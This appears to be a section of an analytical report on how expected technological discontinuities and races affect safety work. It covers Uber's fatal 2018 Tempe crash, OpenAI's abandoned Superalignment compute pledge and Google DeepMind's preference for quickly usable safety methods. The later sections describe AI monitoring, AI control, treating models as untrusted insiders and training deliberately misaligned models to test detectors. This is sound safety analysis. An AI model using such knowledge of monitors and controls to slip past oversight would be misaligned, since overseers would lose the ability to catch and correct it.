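The first row may overstate the error, because a rival can spoil a project with a related discovery that the archive wouldn't match to that project, but the gap in citations is harder to dismiss.

The error matters because scientists decide how long to work based on the penalty they expect for losing. Suppose a team believes there is a 72% chance that it has a rival, and that the rival is equally likely to have started at any time from a year before it to a year after. Each month of delay then lowers the team's chance of winning by three percentage points. In the formula for the best time to stop, a 21% penalty for losing adds about 8 percentage points a year to the team's discount rate. A team that mistakenly expects a 59% penalty adds about 27 points, and so behaves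 as if it faced a hazard rate of about a quarter per year.

The leaders of AI developers could overestimate the winner's share in the same way. Structural biologists did so even with more than a thousand finished races to learn from, and no race to automate AI research has finished yet. But the split in AI could also be more lopsided than 56–44. Patents may be a closer comparison for companies, because the law rewards the first to file. According to Jotwell, a legal review site, some scholars have long worried that this encourages inventors to rush to the patent office and refine their inventions less.

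### What the comparison implies for safety work

A low-quality protein structure can mislead other scientists, but it injures nobody directly, and another team can redo it. Quality in this research therefore differs from safety in advanced AI, where some failures might leave no chance of a second attempt. A developer that would suffer all the harm from such a failure would have more reason to be careful than a structural biologist has, unless it expected a rival to take the same risk anyway.

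The work that scientists skimped on, such as growing better crystals and repeating experiments, takes only weeks or months and improves the current paper, much as testing improves the current AI model. A short horizon alone gives a firm little reason to cut such work. Scientists in ordinary laboratories also had no obvious reason to expect their field to end sooner than scientists in structural genomics groups did. This evidence therefore suggests that an AI developer that shortens its tests before a launch is more likely to be responding to rivals than to an expected discontinuity.

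A smaller gap in credit between first and second place should reduce the pressure. Some journals now promise to consider papers whose results another team published a few months earlier. In the simulations in *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help*, scientists who competed to be first moved towards smaller and less reliable studies, and giving more credit for second place weakened this effect. Faster decisions by journals risked lowering quality.

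Hill and Stein recount that structural biologists once had a custom that limited competition. A scientist who had grown crystals of a protein could announce it, and others would usually leave them to solve the structure. Teams still competed at the uncertain early stage, where several attempts made success more likely, but the winner could then take the time to work carefully. The custom became too hard to enforce as the field grew and the supply of unsolved proteins shrank, and scientists began to keep their projects secret.

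## Uber's self-driving programme and the 2018 death in Tempe

In August 2016 Travis Kalanick, then chief executive of the ride-hailing company Uber, said that the company's survival would depend on self-driving cars. Nineteen months later, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, examined how Uber had managed safety. Few companies have left such good evidence of both their leaders' expectations and their handling of safety.

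### What Uber's leaders expected

In an interview for Biz Carson's *Travis Kalanick on Uber's bet on self-driving cars*, Kalanick said that if Uber was not at least "tied for first" in self-driving cars, the winner would launch a far cheaper or better ride-hailing network, and "then Uber is no longer a thing". He didn't know when this would happen but called it "a years thing not a decade thing". If he meant even odds within five years, that implies a hazard rate of about 13% a year.

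He backed this belief with money. Fortune (2016) reported that on the day of the interview, Uber announced a $300 million deal with Volvo and the purchase of Otto, a start-up developing self-driving trucks. FreightWaves' *Uber planned on running 13,000 self-driving taxis by 2019* describes court papers containing projections from 2016, which put the fleet at 13,000 by 2019 and at 75,000, across 13 cities, by 2022. Bratic, an expert witness for Uber, later dismissed the projections as speculative, but he was arguing for lower damages.

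The papers come from a lawsuit by Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's self-driving project. Waymo accused Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer who founded Otto, of taking its trade secrets to Uber. In February 2016 Levandowski texted Kalanick that "second place is first looser", and Kalanick agreed, according to CBS News' *Ex-Uber CEO Weaves Tale Of Google Betrayal In Legal Battle*. Levandowski later proposed that they "take all the shortcuts we can find". When Kalanick heard in June that a partnership with Google was off, Levandowski told him that at least they now knew it was "a zero sum game", according to Axios' *Uber releases the Travis Kalanick and Anthony Levandowski text messages* (2017). Their fear had some basis, since internal Google documents described plans to "consume" all of Uber's profits by 2025.

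These messages are good evidence of what the two men believed, but weak evidence about safety. Waymo's lawyers chose them to support their argument that Kalanick put winning above the law, and "shortcuts" could have meant many things. The most damning message, "We don't need redundant brakes & steering", does concern safety, but Levandowski wrote it to Google's co-founder Larry Page while still working at Google, as Sarah Jeong noted in *Uber's former head of self-driving cars put safety second*.

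### How the crash happened

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's own data.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", discarding her earlier positions at each switch |
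| 1.2 | The software recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up from her phone |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds as the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the wheel |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

The software never recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber knew that people did this, because it trained its operators to watch for them.

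Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay to stop the car from reacting violently to false alarms. After that second, the car would brake hard only if doing so within the system's limits could still prevent a crash. Otherwise, it would just sound an alarm and slow down gradually, even though braking hard would have softened the impact.

Uber had also arranged for Volvo's own automatic braking to switch off whenever the self-driving system was on. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the car had no way to prioritise conflicting brake commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path, assuming perfect sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three.

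The only remaining safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

### What the Safety Board found about Uber's management

Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division or formal safety plan. Its head of operations also served as safety manager but had no experience in safety management.

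Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. In September and October, after fitting a tablet that made recording simpler, Uber gave both jobs to one person. Uber told the NTSB that the change allowed it to run more test cars. The investigators concluded that the change removed a safeguard and gave the remaining operator more to do.

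A camera in each car filmed the operator, but supervisors seldom watched the recordings unless someone had reported a problem. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phone use between April 2017 and February 2018, which should have suggested that others were breaking it too. The investigators found no sign that anyone had checked recordings of the operator in the Tempe crash.

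The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed by assessing risks poorly, overseeing its operators weakly and failing to guard against their growing complacency, and it attributed all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. It did not name competition, internal deadlines or an expectation of disruptive technological change as causes, but it was investigating safety arrangements rather than business strategy.

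### What insiders and commentators inferred

Evidence that the unit faced internal deadlines comes mostly from journalists. Dara Khosrowshahi, who replaced Kalanick in 2017, had considered closing the unit, according to a *New York Times* report quoted by Boing Boing (2018). He was due to visit Arizona in April 2018, and the team wanted to give him a ride without human intervention. Autofile, also citing the *New York Times*, reported that the unit was under pressure to offer a driverless service by the end of the year.

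In a November 2018 investigation by Business Insider, seven current and former employees said that the unit's leaders feared closure and wanted to impress the new chief executive. In November 2017 a product document set a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride for a year-end demonstration. Two days later, engineers announced that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard on its own. 4brad's *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* blames this push for comfort. The timing is suggestive, but the engineers wrote in their email that they were making the change because sudden manoeuvres could endanger other drivers.

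According to Fortune (2018), operations manager Robbie Miller warned executives days before the crash that "cars are routinely in accidents resulting in damage". The NTSB counted 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode over about 18 months, roughly two a month. This supports Miller's claim about frequency but is little evidence of fault, since in 33 of them another vehicle had hit Uber's car.

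Bruce Landsberg, the agency's vice chairman, suggested in a separate statement that Uber dropped the second person partly because "everything was going so well". According to company documents reported by the *New York Times*, however, Uber was struggling as of March 2018 to reach its target of 13 miles between human interventions.

### Applying the three tests

Kalanick and Levandowski clearly expected a discontinuity that would give the winner most of the gains. But Uber fired Levandowski in May 2017 and investors pushed Kalanick out a month later, before Uber removed the second operator. Khosrowshahi considered closing the unit, which he would hardly have done if he had thought Uber's survival depended on it, although he later became convinced that it mattered to the company's long-term prospects. The case therefore passes the first test for the decision to build the programme quickly,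 but does not clearly pass it for the removal of the second operator, the best-documented safety cut.

On the second test, Uber halved the number of people watching each car. Its total spending on operators may not have fallen, because it used the freed operators to run more cars. Employees quoted in Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars* said the same two drivers could now log twice as many miles.

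A second operator also improves safety on the same drive, which is about as soon as any safety work can. With a hazard rate of 13% and the earlier example's other numbers, the slow reliability programme is worth 0.61 and the quick safeguard 1.34. A short horizon alone therefore doesn't explain why Uber cut the second operator, a quick safeguard.

The safety work Uber had never developed fits the claim better. Uber estimated that a full safety management system, with formal procedures for finding and controlling risks, takes four to five years to put in place. One employee told Business Insider that simulation, which lets engineers test software off the road, was "almost nonexistent" because "We just didn't invest in it." But a young programme may lack such things for many reasons, and neither the investigators nor the employees said that managers had rejected this work because they expected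 a discontinuity soon.

On the third test, several other explanations are possible. Shortage of money is an unlikely one, since the unit was spending about $600 million a year, although it is associated with more injuries in other industries. A race with competitors explains the operator decision well, because Uber was behind and more cars meant more test miles. Harm to pedestrians is also partly an externality, though Uber paid heavily for this crash.

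The demonstration can't easily explain why Uber removed the second operator, since Uber did so before the November document appeared. It could have influenced the braking decision. Fear of closure also shortens managers' planning horizons, whatever they believe about technology. Managers who may lose their project in the spring have little reason to start work that will make it safer in three years.

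Weak regulation made the cuts possible. Arizona required no application or safety plan for testing with an operator in the car. A company document quoted in Dailymotion's *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Were Struggling Before Arizona Crash* listed the "favorable regulatory environment" among the state's attractions. But lax rules don't explain why a company would choose to do less. General Motors' subsidiary Cruise used two operators per car, according to Fortune (2019).

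Inexperience probably mattered as well. Uber had founded the unit only in 2015, and the NTSB observed that it lacked staff with a background in safety management. Experienced managers would have known that people are bad at monitoring a machine that seldom fails.

### Waymo and the same prize

Waymo expected a prize just as large. In its complaint against Uber (Waymo, 2017), the company said self-driving cars could become a "trillion dollar industry", and its lawyers planned to ask Levandowski to confirm that companies were racing to be first. In February 2015 Chris Urmson, who ran the project, complained to Google's founders that "we have stopped playing to win" and were trying to "minimize downside". He told them they could be "the headline or the footnote" in the history of transport. These quotations appear in Transport Topics' *Google Emails Show Internal Concern Over Losing Driverless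 Lead* and come from emails that Uber's lawyers had selected.

Levandowski allows an unusually direct comparison of Google and Uber because he took the same attitude to both. In January 2016 he urged Page to deploy the first 1,000 cars as soon as possible, and complained that part of the team seemed "afraid to ship". He left Google that month. John Krafcik, Waymo's chief executive, later testified that he and Levandowski had "different points of view on safety". According to a Bloomberg article quoted by Gruber (2017), Google had rejected Levandowski's earlier plan to sell kits for converting existing cars after Urmson argued that incremental innovations might make cars less safe. Uber bought Levandowski's company and put him in charge of its programme.

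The expectation of a large prize therefore doesn't explain Uber's conduct by itself. The companies also differed in what they stood to lose. Google would have missed an opportunity, while Kalanick thought Uber would cease to exist. In the two-firm race model, both firms compete for the same prize. If a firm like Google keeps half the prize's value when it loses and a firm like Uber keeps nothing, the first puts 23.5% of its resources into speed and the second puts in 30%.

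The other difference is that Google had started in 2009 and was ahead, and a leader can be more cautious than a company that is trying to catch up. Waymo reported nearly 5,600 miles per intervention in California, while Uber's target in Arizona was 13 miles. The roads and probably the counting rules differed, but not by enough to explain so large a gap.

The Truth About Cars' *Freeway Spinouts and Injuries* (2018) recounts crashes and injuries in Google's early programme too. The NTSB didn't examine Waymo's safety management as it did Uber's, and a comparison of two companies can't separate the effects of money, experience and competitive position.

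### What Uber changed, and the sale

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona suspended the company's permission to test a week later. Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. Each car carried two operators again, and a new camera system sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber also created a separate safety department under an experienced safety manager.

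Within nine months of the crash, Uber's engineers had removed the one-second delay. They had also moved Uber's radars to a different frequency so that Volvo's automatic braking could stay on, which suggests that the interference between the two systems had been solvable. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, a car running software from September 2018 braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg.

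Uber lost far more testing time in those nine months off the road than it would have by slowing the programme modestly. Waymo and General Motors kept testing throughout. Uber's managers could not have known that a fatal crash would happen, but even a company that cared only about winning had reason to fear one.

Khosrowshahi told staff in November 2018 that "we have screwed up", Business Insider reported. By then executives had split over the self-driving unit's future, with some urging partnerships or a sale, according to ABC15. A year later Khosrowshahi still expected self-driving cars to take three to five years to start on simple routes. Uber sold the unit in 2020, which Automotive World attributed to a search for profitability. Uber kept its ride-hailing business, although Kalanick had said four years earlier that this would be impossible unless the company was tied for first in self-driving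 technology. The unit's safety management system was not due to be complete until 2024.

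## OpenAI's pledge of a fifth of its computing power to alignment

OpenAI publicly promised the kind of slow safety work that Uber mostly never started. It said it was doing so because superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, might be approaching. In July 2023 it set up a team called Superalignment to find ways to control such systems, and said it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured to the problem. It disbanded the team ten months later.

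### The forecast behind the promise

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. Alignment research is work on making AI systems do what people intend. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the two wrote that superintelligence "seems far off now" but "could arrive this decade", and that it might lead to human extinction. Existing training methods relied on people supervising an AI system's work, which they could not do reliably with a system much smarter than themselves.

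Sutskever and Leike gave themselves four years to solve the core technical problems of alignment. They planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human, then use vast amounts of computing power to multiply its work. The team would first need a way to train AI on tasks that people find hard to judge, and a way to search the resulting model for bad behaviour. It would also train misaligned models to see whether its tests detected them. The plan relied on automating research, which AI leaders now expect to bring a discontinuity.

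If "could arrive this decade" meant even odds by the end of 2029, the hazard rate was about 10% a year, and a four-year programme had roughly a two-in-three chance of finishing in time. Sutskever and Leike probably meant something less definite. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), now OpenAI's chief scientist, recalled that results in mid-2023 had convinced him and a colleague that they would see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" in their lifetime, and that they spent that night at the office wondering how to alert people. He was writing three years later, and a lifetime is much longer than a decade, but his account suggests that senior researchers took the prospect seriously.

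When Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026, he still said the alignment team had been doing "the most important work for the long term", according to Piedmont Exedra (2026), a local news site.

The announcement is better evidence of fear than of a winner-take-most expectation. Sutskever and Leike did not predict that the first company to build superintelligence would take most of the gains, or that OpenAI's products would lose their value. OpenAI also needed to spend little until it had to keep its promise, whereas Kalanick had committed hundreds of millions of dollars at Uber based on his forecast.

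### What the fifth was a fifth of

OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The plainest reading is that OpenAI would take a fifth of the computing power it had, or had on order, in July 2023 and use it for alignment by July 2027.

Many people understood the promise as a fifth of all OpenAI's computing power. The South China Morning Post left out "to date" and wrote of the computing power that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years". Leike himself shortened the promise on Twitter, writing that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reported.

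The difference is large for a company that is growing fast. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in the first year and the amount doubled every year, reaching 800 in the fourth. A fifth of the original stock is 20 units. If alignment research received 20 units every year, its share after t years would be

20% / 2ᵗ

Even this assumes that OpenAI meant 20 units a year, and it never made that clear. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that someone familiar with the team complained that the team was never told how to calculate the amount. The promise might have meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% to 2% a year for three years with most of the total in the fourth. The table shows what share of OpenAI's growing capacity each version would give to alignment.

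| Version of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of all computing power | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20% of the 2023 stock each year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 5.3% |
| 5% of the 2023 stock each year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| 1% of the 2023 stock for three years, then 17% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.1% | 1.3% |

Alignment research would receive 300 units over the four years in the first version, fifteen times the 20 it would receive in each of the last two. The amount in the second version never falls, but it would probably support less research each year, because experiments on the newest models need more computing power as the models grow.

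The yearly doubling is an assumption, though OpenAI's purchases have certainly been large compared with its 2023 stock of computing power. According to a letter US senator Elizabeth Warren sent to OpenAI, the company committed to spending roughly $1.4 trillion over eight years and agreed in September 2025 to buy at least 10 gigawatts of computing power from the chipmaker Nvidia.

However, growth in OpenAI's total computing power can't explain what happened in the short time the team existed. If the total doubled every year, a fixed amount that began as 20% of it would still have been about 11% after ten months.

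### Refused requests

About six people familiar with the team all told Kahn that it never received anything close to a fifth of the July 2023 stock. OpenAI reviewed its allocation of computing power every quarter, and the team's regular budget was far below the promised level. Researchers could also ask between reviews for extra graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models, but OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions.

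The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said that a lack of computing power held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Leike resigned in May 2024, the same week Sutskever's departure became public. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for computing power, according to CNN (2024). OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned the remaining members, who had numbered about 25.

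Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some may have resented OpenAI, which did not respond to Kahn's questions. But several described the same refusals, and Leike complained under his own name of the same shortage of computing power. This is strong evidence that the team received much less than it expected, although none of these people gave a measured figure for its share.

It is less certain whether OpenAI had broken its promise by May 2024. If most of the computing power was due in the fourth year, the company still had until 2027. A late peak would suit a plan whose last step needed the most computing power. But if superintelligence had a 10% chance of arriving each year, there was a 27% chance that it would arrive before the fourth year began, and the team was already asking for more computing power than it got.

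These accounts also compare the team's resources with what OpenAI promised rather than with its earlier spending. Leike said in 2023 that most of OpenAI's previous alignment team had joined Superalignment. The new team may have had more computing power than its predecessor even if it received only a small part of what OpenAI had announced.

### How OpenAI later described the promise

In the summer of 2024, a group of senators wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it planned to honour its commitment to devote "20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety" (U.S. Senate, 2024). Their wording also left out the pledge's limit to computing power OpenAI already had. OpenAI replied that it would uphold the commitment over multiple years, and that it had always intended the computing power for safety efforts across the company rather than for one team. Sam Altman, the chief executive, repeated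 in a post quoted by NDTV that the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company".

The original announcement partly supports this account. It described Superalignment as OpenAI's main bet on basic research and added that "we expect many teams to contribute". But it reserved the computing power for aligning superintelligence, and listed the safety of current models such as ChatGPT as separate, existing work. Altman's version could include both, so OpenAI could meet a promise of long-horizon research by testing and monitoring its current products. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported that monitoring added a compute overhead of about 20% in August 2026. That monitoring might count towards Altman's version but would not by itself fulfil the original.

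Some of the team's research continued after the team was disbanded. OpenAI said that it had moved the researchers into its wider research arm. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes thought this change might be sensible, though he found the critics' scepticism reasonable. Researchers who work beside the builders of new models may find it easier to influence them, but harder to keep slow projects from being set aside for the next launch.

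Long-term safety work at OpenAI appears to have shrunk, judging by staff numbers. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety remained by August 2024. Kokotajlo, who had left because he distrusted the company's leaders, described people "individually giving up", so the fall came at least partly from resignations rather than job cuts. He also said that some of those who remained could continue similar projects on other teams.

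### Whether a short horizon explains the neglect

An expected discontinuity can in principle explain both why OpenAI made the pledge and why it neglected it. Suppose a safeguard costs 1, needs four years of research and prevents a loss of 6 when the discontinuity comes. At a discount rate of 10%, the safeguard is worth 0.63 if the yearly chance of a discontinuity is 2%, 1.34 if it is 10% and 0.93 if it is 25%. A firm whose estimate rises from 2% to 10% should therefore start the research, but at 25% it should not, because the discontinuity would probably come before the research was finished.

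Stopping a safeguard partway is harder to justify than never starting it. After one year, with three still to go, the same safeguard is worth 1.36 even at a hazard rate of 25%, and the firm has already paid part of the cost. A short horizon would explain why OpenAI abandoned the programme after ten months only if its leaders had drastically shortened their forecast or had concluded that the research wasn't working. None of Kahn's sources described such a change in forecast.

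The best evidence for a short horizon comes from Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who called for "a very tight feedback loop" and "rigorous testing" after Leike resigned. Kahn took this to mean much more emphasis on testing models in development than on theories about making future ones safe. The claim predicts this shift from long-horizon to short-horizon work, but Altman and Brockman gave a different reason for it, that "empirical understanding can help inform the way forward". Leike also had some sympathy with working on near-term systems. In 2023 he had said that aligning the next generation of models was far easier than aligning a superintelligence, and was the problem people actually needed to solve.

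Besides slow research, Leike complained in 2024 that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." Those processes also protect current models, so a short time horizon doesn't explain their neglect. Some of the computing power that OpenAI refused the team might also have produced results quickly, since the team had taken only five months to publish its first major experiments.

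### Products, scarce chips and a divided leadership

Competition for chips is a simpler explanation. The GPUs that the Superalignment team requested could also train the next model or serve paying customers. Like the booming metal mines, OpenAI was not short of money, since Microsoft had agreed to invest $10 billion in 2023 alone.

Rosie Campbell, a former member of another OpenAI safety team, testified in the Musk trial that the company had shifted its focus from research toward commercial products. Piedmont Exedra reported her view that computing power was necessary for those products but "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Her account supports the idea that products came first, but she was a witness for Musk's side. It also doesn't show where the computing power denied to Superalignment went. The advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according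 to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. The case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission, so the verdict doesn't settle whether it kept its promise on computing power.

The quarrel among OpenAI's leaders also hurt the team. Sutskever was on the board and voted to remove Altman in November 2023. Altman returned within days after most of the staff rebelled, and Sutskever never went back to work. Superalignment had lost the only member with enough influence to argue successfully for its share of computing power. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's access to it got worse after this.

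Another source told Kahn that the shortage had existed from the start. The two accounts could both be true if competition for chips caused the shortage and Sutskever's fall made it worse. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that Sutskever confirmed in court that he had considered action against Altman for at least a year before the vote. He was therefore already thinking about removing Altman when OpenAI announced that he would lead its most ambitious safety project. His quarrel with Altman was partly about safety, since his report to the board accused Altman of creating an environment unsuited to developing AGI safely.

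OpenAI made the promise because it expected superintelligence, and nothing suggests that its leaders had stopped expecting it when they refused the team's requests. Scarce chips and the loss of Sutskever explain the timing of the neglect better than the forecast does. The forecast may still have contributed by making OpenAI more eager to train the next model before its rivals did. OpenAI's quarterly allocations would help test this. If its leaders refused extra chips to most research teams, they were probably protecting capacity for customers. If they refused Superalignment but granted similar requests from the teams building more capable models, the race with rivals would be the more likely explanation.

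## Google DeepMind's choice of quickly usable safety research

In April 2025 Google DeepMind's safety researchers published a plan that favoured methods they could use at short notice. They said one reason was that they might have little time. OpenAI had responded to a similar forecast by announcing a four-year research programme, Superalignment. Comparing the two responses helps to show whether expecting a discontinuity changes the kind of safety work a firm does as well as the amount.

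### What the plan assumes about time

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) planned for AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They were highly uncertain when it would arrive but found it plausible by 2030. They thought AI might also speed up its own development by automating research, leaving "very little calendar time" to notice problems and react.

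Google DeepMind wanted an "anytime" approach, meaning safeguards that a developer can put in place quickly if necessary. It acknowledged that some methods might offer stronger theoretical guarantees, but it is "unclear that they will be ready in time", while others are "ad hoc, empirical, and ready sooner, but with rough edges".

The plan also assumes "approximate continuity", by which Shah and colleagues meant that AI's general abilities will not leap ahead while computing power, data and research effort grow gradually. This still allows for a discontinuity in calendar time, because they set no limit on how fast abilities might grow from one year to the next. If AI automates AI research, research effort itself will surge, and they saw a significant chance of a large jump in calendar time.

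A growth model they discussed shows how progress can be smooth in one sense and sudden in the other. Let A be the efficiency of AI software. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computing power, then

dA/dt = g × A¹⁺ᵏ

Here g is a constant, and k is positive if better AI researchers speed up progress more than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down. Each doubling of A takes 2⁻ᵏ times as long as the one before. If k is 0.2 and the first doubling takes a year, the tenth takes about three and a half months. The estimates of k that Shah and colleagues cited are below zero for computer chess and typically above zero for four other kinds of software, but they are too imprecise to settle whether k is positive.

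Google DeepMind prefers quickly usable methods partly because it assumes AI abilities will grow gradually. If they do, researchers can test and repair a safeguard on each new model and leave the dangers of much stronger systems for later. This reason would hold even if AGI were thirty years away, so short timelines don't fully explain the preference. The plan also rests on assumptions about technology, not on a forecast that Google's business will lose its value or that the first company to build AGI will take most of the gains. Google DeepMind's choice therefore only partly passes the first test.

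### What the plan favours and leaves aside

Most of the plan is work that fits into current ways of building AI. One example is amplified oversight, in which AI helps people judge answers they could not check alone. Two copies of a model might point out flaws in each other's work to a human judge. Another example is monitoring, in which a system that uses little compute checks everything a model does and passes suspicious cases to one that uses more. The plan also uses an approach from computer security, treating the model as an untrusted insider with limited access.

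Shah and colleagues left out agent foundations (the mathematical theory of goal-directed reasoning), the science of why deep learning works, and formal methods, which aim to prove that software behaves as intended. They wrote that this research was worth investing in because it could provide more safety over a longer period, but thought that quicker methods suited "a frontier AI developer's mainline safety approach". Their position does not settle who should fund the slower research.

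### How the work had changed by 2026

In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) described their team as "fully in the midgame" and more focused on getting its research into Google's products. The clearest change was in alignment. The team had previously preferred conceptual approaches that might work for superintelligence. It had avoided working on the current problems of Gemini, Google's main AI model, because that work took a lot of effort and the problems seemed a poor guide to future risks. It now works with the Gemini teams on how they train their models.

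Shah and Farquhar said Google DeepMind chose quickly usable safety research partly to prepare for short timelines, in which near-future Gemini models would themselves drive AI research. This is direct evidence that expecting short timelines can move researchers from long-horizon to short-horizon work. However, they also argued that today's models are probably similar enough to the ones that will speed up research for the lessons to carry over, and that early choices may have lasting effects on later systems.

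The team also continued slower work, proving a theorem about what capable AI agents must learn about their surroundings and developing the theory of AI debate. In a 2026 hiring post, Google DeepMind said it expected a growing share of the team's effort to go into putting research into practice, but planned to keep investing in ways to align very powerful systems. It also conceded that the team had probably been late to some useful work on present systems because it had focused on future ones, so the shift may partly correct an earlier imbalance.

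Google DeepMind's rules for dangerous models have grown more detailed. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets levels of ability at which a model might cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Version 3.1, published in April, added lower levels for less severe risks, with lighter obligations. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called this an improvement but found the new governance section thin and the framework still dependent on the company's own judgement. By October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) listed AI control, which limits the harm a misaligned model can do, among the model's safeguards.

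Google also reorganised some short-horizon work. *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reported that 90 specialists who assess Gemini's risks would move in September from Google DeepMind to the part of Google that handles public policy. The move changes who manages the work but is not evidence that Google spends more or less on it.

### Reasons other than a short horizon

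Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of AI models, changed its approach partly because experiments failed. It had once aimed to reverse-engineer models completely. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a model's internal activity into parts that people might understand. The team predicted that classifiers built from these parts would work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team announced that it would instead choose projects by their measurable progress on practical safety problems.

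Even a firm under no time pressure should drop a method that keeps failing. But the Google DeepMind team could not rule out that more ambitious work would succeed with more time and investment, and a short horizon makes a firm less willing to provide either. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critical reply, acknowledged that such slow, uncertain work is hard to win support for "when safety pressure is high and timelines are short".

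Google DeepMind also has an engineering reason for this choice. Rohin Shah, who leads the safety team, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin in December 2025 that his team had plenty of ideas and that implementing them was harder. A Gemini model has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, and a change that improves safety can interfere with several others. Over the previous year or two, the team had increasingly needed people who would "do the obvious thing and land it". Any company whose safety research has matured would face this problem, whether or not it expected a disruptive discontinuity.

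Shah's view of the risk also favours quick work. In the transcript published by 80,000 Hours, he stressed that he was not speaking for Google and called catastrophic misalignment plausible but not the default outcome. He expected many problems to appear early enough for researchers to work on them. Someone who believes that would choose to improve methods by trial and error on almost any timeline. He also told Wiblin that he expected years, not months, to pass between the first automated AI researchers and a full explosion of progress. His team usually looks ahead "somewhere between three months and five years", according to an excerpt in *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety*, so an eight-year project would fall outside its plans even without an imminent discontinuity.

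### Whether AI can do the slow research later

The argument for quick work is that research finished after the discontinuity comes too late to make it safer, and that AI may soon do slow research much faster than people can. Shah told Wiblin that safety research closely resembles the research that makes models more capable, so AI that speeds up one should speed up the other if the company is willing to provide the computing power. He saw little point in preparing in detail for tools that nobody could yet describe.

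Suppose a project needs eight years of human work, but after three years AI takes over and works ten times as fast. If people start now, AI finishes the remaining five years of work in six months, and the project is complete after 3.5 years. If everyone waits for AI, it is complete after 3.8 years, so three years of human effort bring the result forward by less than four months. If AI only doubles the speed, the same effort brings it forward by 18 months. The case for waiting therefore depends heavily on how much AI speeds up this kind of research, and even four months could matter once progress has accelerated.

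Researchers disagree about that speed. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most capabilities research will speed up tenfold before safety research does, because capabilities research has clearer measures of success and relies more on engineering than on new insights. If that is right, a company that postpones slow safety work will fall further behind on safety when it hopes to catch up.

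Some safety tasks are already automated. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* distinguishes automating a process that people have designed from automating research itself, including the ideas. Anthropic has done the first. It aimed to build an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons that would at least match the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to do the same. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met this goal with an automated system in October, almost three months early. For research itself, Africa, writing around April 2026, expected AI to manage week-long tasks by mid-2027 if progress continued at a moderate pace, which would be enough for open-ended experiments but not for a whole research cycle.

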